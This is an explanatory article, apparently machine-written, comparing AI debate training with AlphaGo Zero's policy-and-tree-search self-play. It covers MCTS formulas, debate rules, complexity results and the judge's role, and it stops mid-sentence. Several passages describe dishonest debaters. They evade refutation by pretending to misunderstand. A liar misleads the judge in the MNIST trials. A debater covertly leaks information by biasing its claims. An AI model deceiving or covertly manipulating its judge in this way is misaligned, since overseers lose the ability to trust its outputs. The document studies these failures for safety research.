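# Debate Self-Play Compared with Policy and Search in Game-Playing AI

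## How do game-playing programs combine a policy with search, and how is AI debate played?

AI debate is a method of training AI systems in which two copies of a model argue before a judge, and the copy the judge picks earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, for questions whose answers are too hard for a person to check unaided. Their introduction compares it with AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind had published a few months earlier. Those programs learn by *self-play*, playing against themselves and training on the results. They also combine a fast trained function that suggests moves with a slow search that looks ahead before the program chooses one. Debate training also uses self-play, but it is less obvious how much else the two methods have in common.

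### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random play, learned only from its own games, and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

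At its centre is one neural network, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write as

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current position with its recent history, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. The first output, $p$, gives a probability to each possible move, which is either a play on one of the board's 361 points or a pass. A trained function that does this is a *policy*. The second output, $v$, is a number that estimates how the game will end from $s$ for the player about to move. A function that makes such an estimate is a *value function*. Silver and colleagues describe $v$ as a probability of winning, but they train it on outcomes of −1 for a loss and +1 for a win, so 0 means even chances and 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

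The program could simply play the move with the highest $p$. Instead it first runs a *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. During training each search consisted of 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. For every move $a$ from every position $s$ in the tree, the program stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, a running total $W(s,a)$ of the evaluations found beyond that move, their mean $Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a)$, and a prior probability $P(s,a)$, which is the network's $p$ for that move. One simulation goes as follows:

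1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a leaf, a position that it has not yet expanded.
2. The network evaluates the leaf once. Its $p$ supplies the priors for the moves that lead on from there, and its $v$ supplies a score.
3. The program goes back up the path, adds one to each visit count on the way and updates each mean with the new score.

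The name is left over from older Go programs, which scored a leaf by playing fast, random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses $v$ instead.

Most of the cleverness is in the first step. At each position $s$ on the way down, the program takes the move

$$a = \arg\max_a \big( Q(s,a) + U(s,a) \big), \qquad U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$\arg\max_a$ means "the move $a$ for which the sum is largest". $Q$ is the mean result so far. $U$ is an exploration term that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move gets more visits. The sum under the root runs over all moves $b$ from the position, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores.

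An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1 and that 100 simulations have passed through the current position. Move A has had 60 of them, with a mean value of 0.10 and a prior of 0.4. Move B has had 15, with a mean of 0.05 and a prior of 0.3. A scores 0.10 + 0.4 × 10/61, about 0.17, and B scores 0.05 + 0.3 × 10/16, about 0.24. The next simulation therefore goes through B, even though its mean value is lower. If B's mean is still 0.05 after eleven more visits, A has the higher score again.

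When the simulations are over, the visit counts at the root (the current position) become a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N_b^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly $\pi$ concentrates on the most-visited move. $N_a$ is the visit count of move $a$ at the root, and the sum runs over all moves $b$ available there. With $\tau = 1$, each move's probability equals its share of the visits; as $\tau$ approaches 0, the most-visited move gets nearly all the probability. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero used $\tau = 1$ for the first 30 moves to produce varied positions, and a temperature close to 0 after that. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search could try any move.

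### How it learns from its own games

In a training game the program plays both sides. It runs a search before every move and draws the move from $\pi$. When the game ends, the rules give a winner, and the program stores each position $s_t$ of the game together with its search probabilities $\pi_t$ and an outcome $z_t$, which is +1 if the player to move at $s_t$ went on to win and −1 otherwise. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

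$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If $v$ is 0.4, the penalty is 0.36 when the player wins and 1.96 when the player loses. The middle term is a cross-entropy, in which $\pi^{\top}\log p$ is the sum of $\pi_a \log p_a$ over all moves $a$. For a given $\pi$, the cross-entropy is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$. The last term, with $c$ set to 0.0001, discourages large weights to guard against overfitting.

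So $p$ learns to produce immediately the move probabilities that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find, and $v$ learns to predict who won. The search probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the raw $p$ does, which is why Silver and colleagues call MCTS a "policy improvement operator", meaning a procedure that turns a policy into a stronger one. The updated network then guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger, and the process repeats. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) saw this loop as a model for training safe AI systems, half a year before he and his co-authors published their debate proposal.

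*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that the target $\pi$ is available as soon as the search at each position finishes, while the target $z$ is available only when the game ends. A 200-move game therefore yields 200 search results to imitate but only one game outcome to predict.

The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games; a larger network later played 29 million games over 40 days. In both runs, a new version of the network began generating games only after it had won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped that test when they built AlphaZero, which updates one network continually. They also cut the search to 800 simulations, allowed for draws by letting $z$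 be 0, and applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. They kept the same loss, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still gives.

For decades, chess programs had searched by estimating a position's *minimax value*, the result when both sides play their best moves. AlphaZero instead averages the evaluations in the part of the tree beyond a move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the stray errors in its evaluations tend to cancel over many positions, whereas a minimax search passes the largest errors up to the root of the tree.

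### The game tree, the search tree and the game

People often refer to "the tree" when discussing these programs without saying which tree they mean. The *game tree* contains all the ways a game could go, whether or not anyone examines them. Go's game tree is too large to write out, because the first two moves alone can be played in about 130,000 ways and a game can run to 722 moves before AlphaGo Zero's training rules cut it off.

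The *search tree* is the part of the game tree that the program examines before it moves. Each simulation expands at most one new position, so 1,600 simulations from an empty board cannot cover even all the two-move openings. The policy determines which small part of the game tree the program examines.

The game that the program then plays is a single path through the game tree, and a separate search chooses each move.

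AlphaGo Zero gets the training target for $p$ from a search tree and the target for $v$ from a finished game. Silver and colleagues confusingly describe the simulations inside a search as "simulated games of self-play". Such a simulation normally stops at a leaf, where $v$ is used instead of playing out the rest of the game, and it adds nothing to the stored outcomes.

### The rules of debate

A language model is a policy as well: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. In the game that Irving and colleagues set out, two such models, the debaters, play as follows:

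1. Both debaters receive a question $q$.
2. Each states an answer, $a_0$ and $a_1$. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_{n-1}$, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so that one debater's win is the other's loss, and each maximises its own probability of winning.

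In the fourth step, the judge's instruction is roughly to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. *AI safety via debate* uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because she has in effect admitted that Bali is a better answer than Alaska.

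Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

A statement in a debate can be something other than a sentence, such as a revealed pixel. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's web announcement of the proposal, describes a trial on images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels that they took turns revealing. Each debater had to declare beforehand which digit it would argue for. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games, while the same classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. This task is very different from arguing about a policy paper or a proof, and OpenAI presented the trial as preliminary.

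Experiments with today's language models often use an asymmetric version of debate, in which one player, the *proposer*, gives and defends an answer, and the other, the *critic*, attacks it without having to offer its own. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) call this proposer–critic debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and they use it to help a weak judge decide which answers to programming and logic problems to reward.

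Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and trained a model to play the game. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. Their proposer, again Alice, receives a mathematics problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic, Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique, with a limit of between 50 and 150 words depending on the run. In some runs Alice then writes a rebuttal. Both players reason before they write, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

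The judge is a smaller, weaker model that stays fixed during training. It votes eight times on whether Alice wins. Her reward $r$ is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets $1 - r$. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but the best strategies are the same. Separate penalties apply for breaking the word limit or the required format. One model plays both parts under different prompts and learns from both, much as AlphaGo Zero's single network plays both black and white.

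In the 2018 game, the judge compares two debaters who each defend an answer, while in the game of Kenton and colleagues, the judge decides whether a single answer is correct. Bob gets no reward for agreeing that it is.

### Where the comparison comes from

Irving and colleagues draw the comparison by asking what the best move is in a given Go position. If AlphaZero answers with a move, only someone about as strong as AlphaZero can judge it. But a second copy of the program can respond with a countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. The finished game is a debate about the first move, so they write that one can view "AlphaZero as our debate model with human judge replaced with rules of Go". They took AlphaZero's superhuman performance as a reason for confidence that debate could reach it too.

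"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the parallel between debate and Go by drawing a tree of possible debates beside a tree of possible Go games, with a single path marked in each. The full reason for an answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which is far too large to show. One path is still evidence about the whole tree if strong players on both sides chose it. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess the individual moves can tell which of two professionals is probably better by watching them play once.

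The 2018 paper expresses the hope that training debaters with a self-play algorithm similar to AlphaZero's would bring them close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In its announcement, OpenAI also named AlphaGo Zero and the video game Dota 2 as models for training the debaters, but conceded that self-play has no theoretical guarantee of optimal play.

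Debate most clearly resembles Go in its overall structure, since two sides alternate, play ends, and something outside the players determines who won. The resemblance is much less clear in how moves are chosen. AlphaGo Zero uses simulations, visit counts and a value function to turn a weak policy into a strong one, and the five rules of debate include none of these.

If a debate corresponds to the single game that the program plays, what corresponds to the search tree? The judge's verdict might correspond to the outcome $z$, which the rules of Go settle beyond dispute, or to the estimate $v$, which can be wrong. If no search runs before a debater speaks, something else has to make the debaters better from one round of training to the next. The 2018 proposal also lets a trained system stop once it has stated its answer. Does that answer reflect the result of a debate that was never held, as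 AlphaGo Zero's $p$ reflects the results of earlier searches? The evidence that one path gives about a whole tree is only as good as the players who chose the path and the judge who scored it. It therefore matters whether self-play produces strong arguments, and how training is affected when the judge makes mistakes, since the rules of Go score games without error.

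## What is the search tree in a debate?

Irving and colleagues drew debate as a game tree, beside the tree of Go games. Its root is the question, each branch is something a debater could say next, and each leaf is a finished debate with a verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes any protocol for supervising AI systems in the same way. Every node above the leaves specifies who acts next, every edge is a possible message, and every leaf contains the final decision of the judge, which the paper calls the verifier.

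A debate that two models actually hold is a single path from the root to a leaf. It corresponds to the game that AlphaGo Zero plays, and it has no equivalent of the 1,600 simulations the program runs before each move. A debater whose objection fails can't take it back to see how another would have done. Irving and colleagues mention that trained debaters could simulate debates before answering, to strengthen their answers, but the game doesn't require this.

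Debate therefore has a search tree only if someone adds a search. Its rules define only the game tree, which is enormous. If each of four statements could be any of 1,000 sensible sentences, a single question would allow a trillion different debates, and the judge would read only one of them.

### Why one path can be evidence about the whole tree

The holiday example shows how reading one debate could be enough. Suppose first that the debate stops after the two answers, and that the judge can always tell which of two destinations is better. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so her only safe choice is the best. The judge compares only two places, but if Bob would have named a better place had there been one, Alice's win is also evidence that none of the unmentioned places is better than hers.

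A real judge can't rank every pair, because the judge may forget about the passport. The later statements correct this. The judge may feel sure of Bali after hearing "Bali" and equally sure of Alaska after hearing about the passport, so the debate doesn't end as soon as the judge feels ready to decide. Irving and colleagues also list what the two debaters leave out: Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, it is currently February, and Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. A good travel agent would go through all of this, but a debater has no reason to raise a point that wouldn't change the verdict, so the debate can stay short.

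Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher who had run debates between people, described the same idea in an interview with Filan (2021). One debater has a whole tree of reasons in mind, and the other walks down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If the leaf they reach is sound, the judge can be confident about the whole tree. Barnes added that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent brings up all the relevant criticisms.

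She also distinguished two trees that are easy to confuse. The game tree contains every reply a debater could make, including evasions and bad arguments. The tree of reasons contains only the claims that support an answer. The answer "go to Bali" might be supported by "Bali is warm", "the flights are affordable" and "you can get there in time", with the last claim supported in turn by "your passport will arrive". A good critic uses moves in the game tree to steer the debate towards the weakest claim in the tree of reasons.

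The Alaska and Bali debate isn't a good example of strong play. In an online discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai asked why Alice would bring up the passport if she knows that Bob can answer with the expedited service. A strong Alice would look for a better objection or would have said "Bali" from the start. If honesty is the best strategy, both debaters will probably open with the same answer and have nothing to argue about. Irving agreed that the example was too simple. He replied that the rest of the game doesn't matter once both debaters have given the same true answer, and that the open question is how they behave near that point, for instance whether they would settle on a shared answer that is slightly wrong. Under strong play, then, the judge might learn mostly from the absence of a challenge.

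Experiments with language models support Barnes's condition. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved the judge's verdicts on programming and logic problems only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening stance. Rebuttals, which take the debate further down a path in the tree, had no measurable effect on the accuracy of the verdicts.

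### "There exists" and "for all"

Irving and colleagues make the argument precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, $H$, which takes the question $q$ and the statements and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have no limit on computation.

If $H$ answers the question by itself, it can handle the problems in the class P, those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If Alice may make one statement $x$, she wins when

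$$\exists x \; H(q, x) = 1,$$

that is, when there exists a statement that convinces the judge. This gives the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check once somebody has found them. Irving and colleagues compare P to supervised learning, in which people supply the answers, and NP to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which people only have to recognise a good answer. Now let Bob reply with a statement $y$. Alice wins under best play when

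$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

In words, she has a statement such that the judge sides with her whatever Bob says. This is the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a ladder of problem classes in which each step up adds one more alternation between "there exists" and "for all". A debate of $n$ rounds, with one statement in each, has the formula

$$\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1$$

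and reaches level $n$. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Optimal play in any game whose length is polynomially limited, including Go with a turn limit, belongs to PSPACE.

The formula expresses the minimax value of the game tree, where every leaf is 0 or 1. "There exists" corresponds to Alice choosing the branch with the highest value, and "for all" corresponds to Bob choosing the branch with the lowest.

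An example from the 2018 paper shows how a judge can settle such a question by checking very little. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about a million. She must say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also commits her to a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob points again, and after 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge tests only whether that number is prime, which means checking one leaf of a tree that has about a million.

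Bob can do this only if he knows which half is wrong, so he needs the true counts. The PSPACE result assumes the debaters always have such knowledge, since both play optimally with unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who is slow but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the honest side might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In their own protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and the verifier needs to consult human judgement only a fixed number of times. These protocols apply to fewer problems, because the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning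 in steps that people could, with enough patience, check in full.

The judge may not have to read the whole path. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the input and transcript the judge must inspect is at most proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. One debater writes out each step of the judge's own calculation, the other points to one faulty step, and the judge checks that step. For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of about 20 bits, which is roughly the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of the input. The general bound is the logarithm (to base 2) of the size of the judge's calculation, plus 3, so a calculation of a trillion steps would need about 43 bits. This proof also assumes all-powerful debaters.

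Neither result makes every short debate reliable. Wei Dai noted that the statements in the PSPACE argument can grow with the length of the question and answer. If a designer keeps statements short for safety, a debate about a novel or a large program may need an impractical number of rounds. Limiting the rounds as well would favour answers that have short arguments. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows that limiting the number of arguments can lead to a wrong outcome even under optimal play. In its simplified model, each argument reveals one fact about the world, and each debater may make $N$ arguments. Optimal play gives the truth if the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, but the outcome can be as wrong as possible if it depends on $N+1$. For example, if the question is whether ten conditions all hold, and they do, the honest debater has to reveal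 all ten, while the dishonest one only has to avoid revealing any of them.

Alice's prime count avoids this problem because she made a single statement about half a million numbers and was held to it. A debater who can reveal only one fact at a time cannot make such a statement.

### A tree small enough to work through

In this example, the proposer opens with one of two answers, R (right) or W (wrong). The critic picks one of two replies, the proposer picks one of two rebuttals, and the judge then decides who wins. Because judges are uncertain, each leaf of the tree holds the proposer's probability of winning rather than a 0 or 1. The numbers are invented.

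| Opening answer | Critic's reply | First rebuttal | Second rebuttal | Proposer's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | w1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| W | w2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| R | r1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| R | r2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

To find the minimax values, start from the end. The proposer speaks last and takes the better rebuttal in each row, which gives the final column. The critic foresees this and chooses the reply that leaves the proposer worst off:

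$$V(W) = \min(0.3,\; 0.9) = 0.3, \qquad V(R) = \min(0.7,\; 0.8) = 0.7$$

A proposer who expects the critic to play optimally therefore opens with R, and the debate runs from R through r1 to the first rebuttal.

Kovařík and Carey use the same reasoning to split a debate into two stages, choosing answers and arguing about them. Once the debaters have given their answers, the argument is a zero-sum game in which both sides see everything, so it has a single value under optimal play. Debaters who know those values can choose their answers without working through the arguments again. In the toy tree, a proposer can choose an opening knowing only the numbers 0.3 and 0.7.

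Someone can be certain that R is the better opening after examining four of the eight leaves. Two are the rebuttals to w1, which show that W is worth at most 0.3. The other two are the first rebuttal to each of r1 and r2, which show that R is worth at least 0.7. A single debate visits one leaf, and its result is evidence about the others only if both players had good reasons to pass them over. If the proposer opens with W and a careless critic answers w2, the proposer can win with probability 0.9, which is higher than at any leaf after R.

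A minimax value also does not determine which path the players take when several are equally good. If both rebuttals to r1 had a value of 0.7, the proposer could choose between them for reasons unrelated to the question. Holland and colleagues analyse a protocol in which a debater can use this freedom to leak information about a topic the judge never asked about, by biasing its claims slightly without lowering its chance of winning. The amount leaked can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

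### A debate that really was played by tree search

Irving and colleagues did use a search tree in their 2018 experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The players, one honest and one lying, could reveal only non-black pixels. Irving and colleagues had already trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels.

Both players chose their pixels by MCTS, with 10,000 rollouts (called simulations in the previous section) before each move. The search used AlphaGo Zero's exploration formula with a uniform prior, so every non-black pixel had the same $P$. Each rollout ran down to a leaf, where the judge scored the revealed pixels. After all the rollouts, the player made the move with the most visits. The players had no learned policy or value function, and nothing the search found for one image carried over to the next. The experiment therefore shows how debate works when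 the players can look far ahead, but gives no evidence about training a model to debate. The search also needed an automated judge, because a person could not give 10,000 verdicts before every move. Debate training in 2026 has no such search; Kenton and colleagues sample a single path and branch it at one turn.

Irving and colleagues ran two versions of the game. In one, the liar had to declare its digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two declared digits. In the other, the liar declared nothing and won if the judge chose any wrong digit from all ten. The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the honest player's win rates, averaged over who moved first.

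| Pixels revealed | Judge on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not committed | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Honesty had an advantage in both versions, but with four pixels most of it came from the commitment. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any lie worked. For a fixed set of pixels, the honest player therefore had to beat all nine wrong digits, which is exactly what the judge needs to be right among ten. Having the judge choose between two digits instead of ten therefore does not explain the advantage from commitment.

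The difference comes from when the liar chooses its lie. Without a commitment, it in effect chooses at the leaf, after seeing which pixels the honest player has revealed. It can start by making a 5 look like a 6 and finish by making it look like an 8, so the honest player has to find pixels that rule out all nine wrong digits. When the liar commits, it chooses at the root, and the honest player needs only the pixels that distinguish the true digit from the claimed one. The same pixels are available in both versions, but the liar has far fewer ways to win when it commits.

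In the full debate game, a player's opening answer is their first move and also fixes what they must defend for the rest of the debate. If Alice opens with Alaska and later switches to Hawaii, she loses, whereas a Go player can place a stone and later drop the plan behind it without losing.

The effect of move order supports the same conclusion. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second, a gap of 14 points. With a commitment, it won 87.4% and 90.4%, a gap of 3 points. Kovařík and Carey, who based their model on this experiment, suggest as a rule of thumb that if swapping the order of argument changes the result a lot, the debate is probably poor at finding the truth.

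Some lies still succeeded despite the commitment. They were mostly false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels. The best way to prove that a digit isn't an 8 is to show a black pixel where an 8 would have ink. The rules didn't allow that move, so it wasn't in the search tree and even optimal play couldn't find it.

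A dishonest debater can reinterpret a sentence much more easily than a digit. In late 2019 Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, had people debate physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The dishonest debaters kept avoiding refutation by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or claiming to have meant whichever reading suited them at that moment. The researchers first made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before, which brought the debate closer to a path down a tree of reasons, but the ambiguity remained. They then added *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument continued, so a liar must either settle the details of its story in advance or risk giving inconsistent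 answers. In theory this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. Barnes and colleagues thought that it helped in practice too, although it did nothing about arguments so large that neither debater can find the flaw in them.

### Trees of arguments and trees of subquestions

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, a related proposal with its own tree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a procedure in which a person breaks a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions. Copies of the current model answer these, the person combines the results, and the model trains on the combined answer. Repeating this deepens the tree, because the model that answers the subquestions has already learned to give in one step an answer that used to take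 a person and several copies of the model.

Amplification might split the holiday question into which climates the traveller likes, what the flights cost and whether the passport is ready, and the person needs an answer to each. A debate follows only one branch at each point, and an opponent rather than a neutral questioner chooses it. Amplification is therefore closer than debate to AlphaGo Zero, since the system works at many nodes of a tree before it answers and the model then learns to produce the result directly.

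The two trees can also differ greatly in depth. Suppose there are 1,024 destinations and a person can compare only two at a time. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament. It splits the destinations into two groups of 512, then into groups of 256, and so on for ten levels, with 1,023 comparisons in all. In a debate, Alice names one destination, Bob names a rival, and the judge makes one comparison. The debate's depth stays at two for any number of destinations, while the tournament's depth grows with the logarithm of that number.

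This saving depends entirely on Bob, because the debate fails if he overlooks the better place. Amplification would reach the best destination without any competition, as long as every comparison is right. But Bob's incentive to look for mistakes is useful when the tree is too large to cover. In the discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues, one commenter argued that amplification training may never visit an error deep in the tree of subquestions, whereas a strategic debater could steer towards it. Irving made the related point that a person may find it hard to think of the subquestion that would expose a flaw.

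In complexity theory, debate and amplification are equally powerful, because PSPACE can be defined by either adversarial games of polynomial length or recursion of polynomial depth. Irving and colleagues add that debate loses its advantage in depth if amplification also trains an adversary to choose the subquestions. For some questions, debate doesn't have that advantage anyway. A debater can defeat "Alaska" by naming one better destination, but no single data point can refute a claim about the average of a large data set. The debaters have to halve the data repeatedly, as they did with the primes, so the depth of the debate also grows with the logarithm of the data set's size.

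## What plays the part of the value function: the judge, or a forecast of the judge?

The judge in a debate decides who won a finished game, as the rules do in Go. A value function estimates the result of a game that is still going on. The two are easy to confuse because a judge's verdict, like AlphaGo Zero's $v$, may be a probability and may be wrong. However, a judge who accepts a false answer is wrong about the question, and the proposer still wins and gets the reward. A value function is wrong when it forecasts a win and the proposer goes on to lose, because it should forecast the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.

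Let $s$ be the transcript so far, $T$ a finished debate, and $J(T)$ the judge's score for the proposer, between 0 and 1. The value of $s$ is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,J(T) \mid s,\ \text{both current policies play on}\,\big]$$

$V(s)$ is the average verdict the proposer would get if the two current players continued from $s$ many times. The critic's value is $1 - V(s)$. Once the debate is over, $V(T) = J(T)$, so the judge supplies values only at the leaves of the game tree.

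The minimax value $V^*(s)$ assumes best play instead, so it depends only on the game and the judge, while $V(s)$ also depends on who is playing. In the toy tree of the previous section, $V^*$ was 0.3 for the wrong answer W and 0.7 for the right answer R. Suppose the judge, on hearing only the answer, believes W with probability 0.8 and R with probability 0.6. Suppose also that the proposer always picks the better rebuttal, but the critic finds the best reply only some of the time.

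| Opening answer | Judge's belief after the answer alone | $V$ if the critic finds the best reply 10% of the time | $V$ if the critic finds it 90% of the time | Minimax value $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.7 |

The judge's early belief is a poor value estimate against the good critic, and it ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Against the bad critic, W is the more rewarding opening, as it would be against any critic that finds the best reply less than a fifth of the time. A perfectly accurate value function would therefore also favour W against the bad critic, because it would be predicting the result of a debate in which the critic plays badly.

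AlphaGo Zero's $v$ is also a forecast of this kind. It learns from games in which both sides searched before every move, so it estimates how a game between those players will end. This estimate approaches the minimax value only to the extent that their play approaches optimal play.

There is a reasonable case for calling the judge a value function after all. Old chess programs stopped their search at a fixed depth and put an estimate there. A debate with a limit of three statements could be seen as the start of a longer one, with the verdict as an estimate of how the longer one would end. Irving and colleagues would ideally let a debate run until one side resigns, and at that point the verdict would already equal the value of continuing. This is a fair description of what a designer hopes the verdict will track. In training, though, the longer debate never takes place and the verdict at the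 limit is the reward, so the judge corresponds to the outcome $z$. The nearest thing to a value function in the 2018 game is the forecast that a debater makes when deciding whether to resign. (In prover–estimator debate, a later variant, one player states probabilities, but they concern the truth of claims and are moves in the game.)

### A predictor of human verdicts

Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too expensive for people to judge every debate, so they proposed training a model on human verdicts to judge most of them. If judging is easier than debating, the model can be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. Researchers can check the model by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

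The "predictor" takes a finished debate and predicts what a person would decide. No moves remain to forecast, so despite its name it isn't a value function. Its counterpart in Go would be a program that has learned to score a final board.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, built a judge of this type. Their debaters read a short story and argued for two different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only the arguments and the quotations in them. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts for 851 debate transcripts and 760 transcripts of *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer unopposed. The unmodified model was overconfident, and it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time although the consultant was right in only half the cases. The researchers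 took the fine-tuned judge's confidence from the probabilities it gave to each debater's name as the next word. These probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time.

Part of the judge's training data blurs the distinction between judging a debate and forecasting the verdict. Arnesen and colleagues took some of their consultancies from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). They kept only the first speech of each, but the only verdict available came after the third speech, so they used that as the label. On those examples the judge learned to forecast a later verdict from a partial transcript, which is how one would train a value function. However, they then used the judge only on complete debates.

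### Scoring a speech by playing the debate out

Arnesen and colleagues set the reward for a speech to the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate, which they estimate by finishing the debate several times. They do not use the judge's opinion in the middle of the debate.

Each debate has two turns, and in each turn both debaters speak at once. One debater is the target. It writes two versions of its first speech and the opponent writes one, which makes two alternative transcripts. In the second turn the target again writes two versions for each transcript, so the judge scores four finished debates. Each second speech gets the score of the debate that contains it, and each first speech gets the average score of the two debates that follow from it. If the debates that follow one opening speech score 0.8 and 0.6, and those that follow the other score 0.55 and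 0.45, the two openings score 0.7 and 0.5. Each average is a two-sample estimate of $V$ at the end of the first turn.

The scores then feed into a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Standard DPO records only which response was better. Arnesen and colleagues keep the size of the difference by converting the rewards $r$ into a target probability that speech $y_0$ is better than speech $y_1$:

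$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With $\gamma = 7$, their setting for debate, scores of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target of 0.80. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.53, so the model learns little from a near tie. The model's own preference between the speeches is

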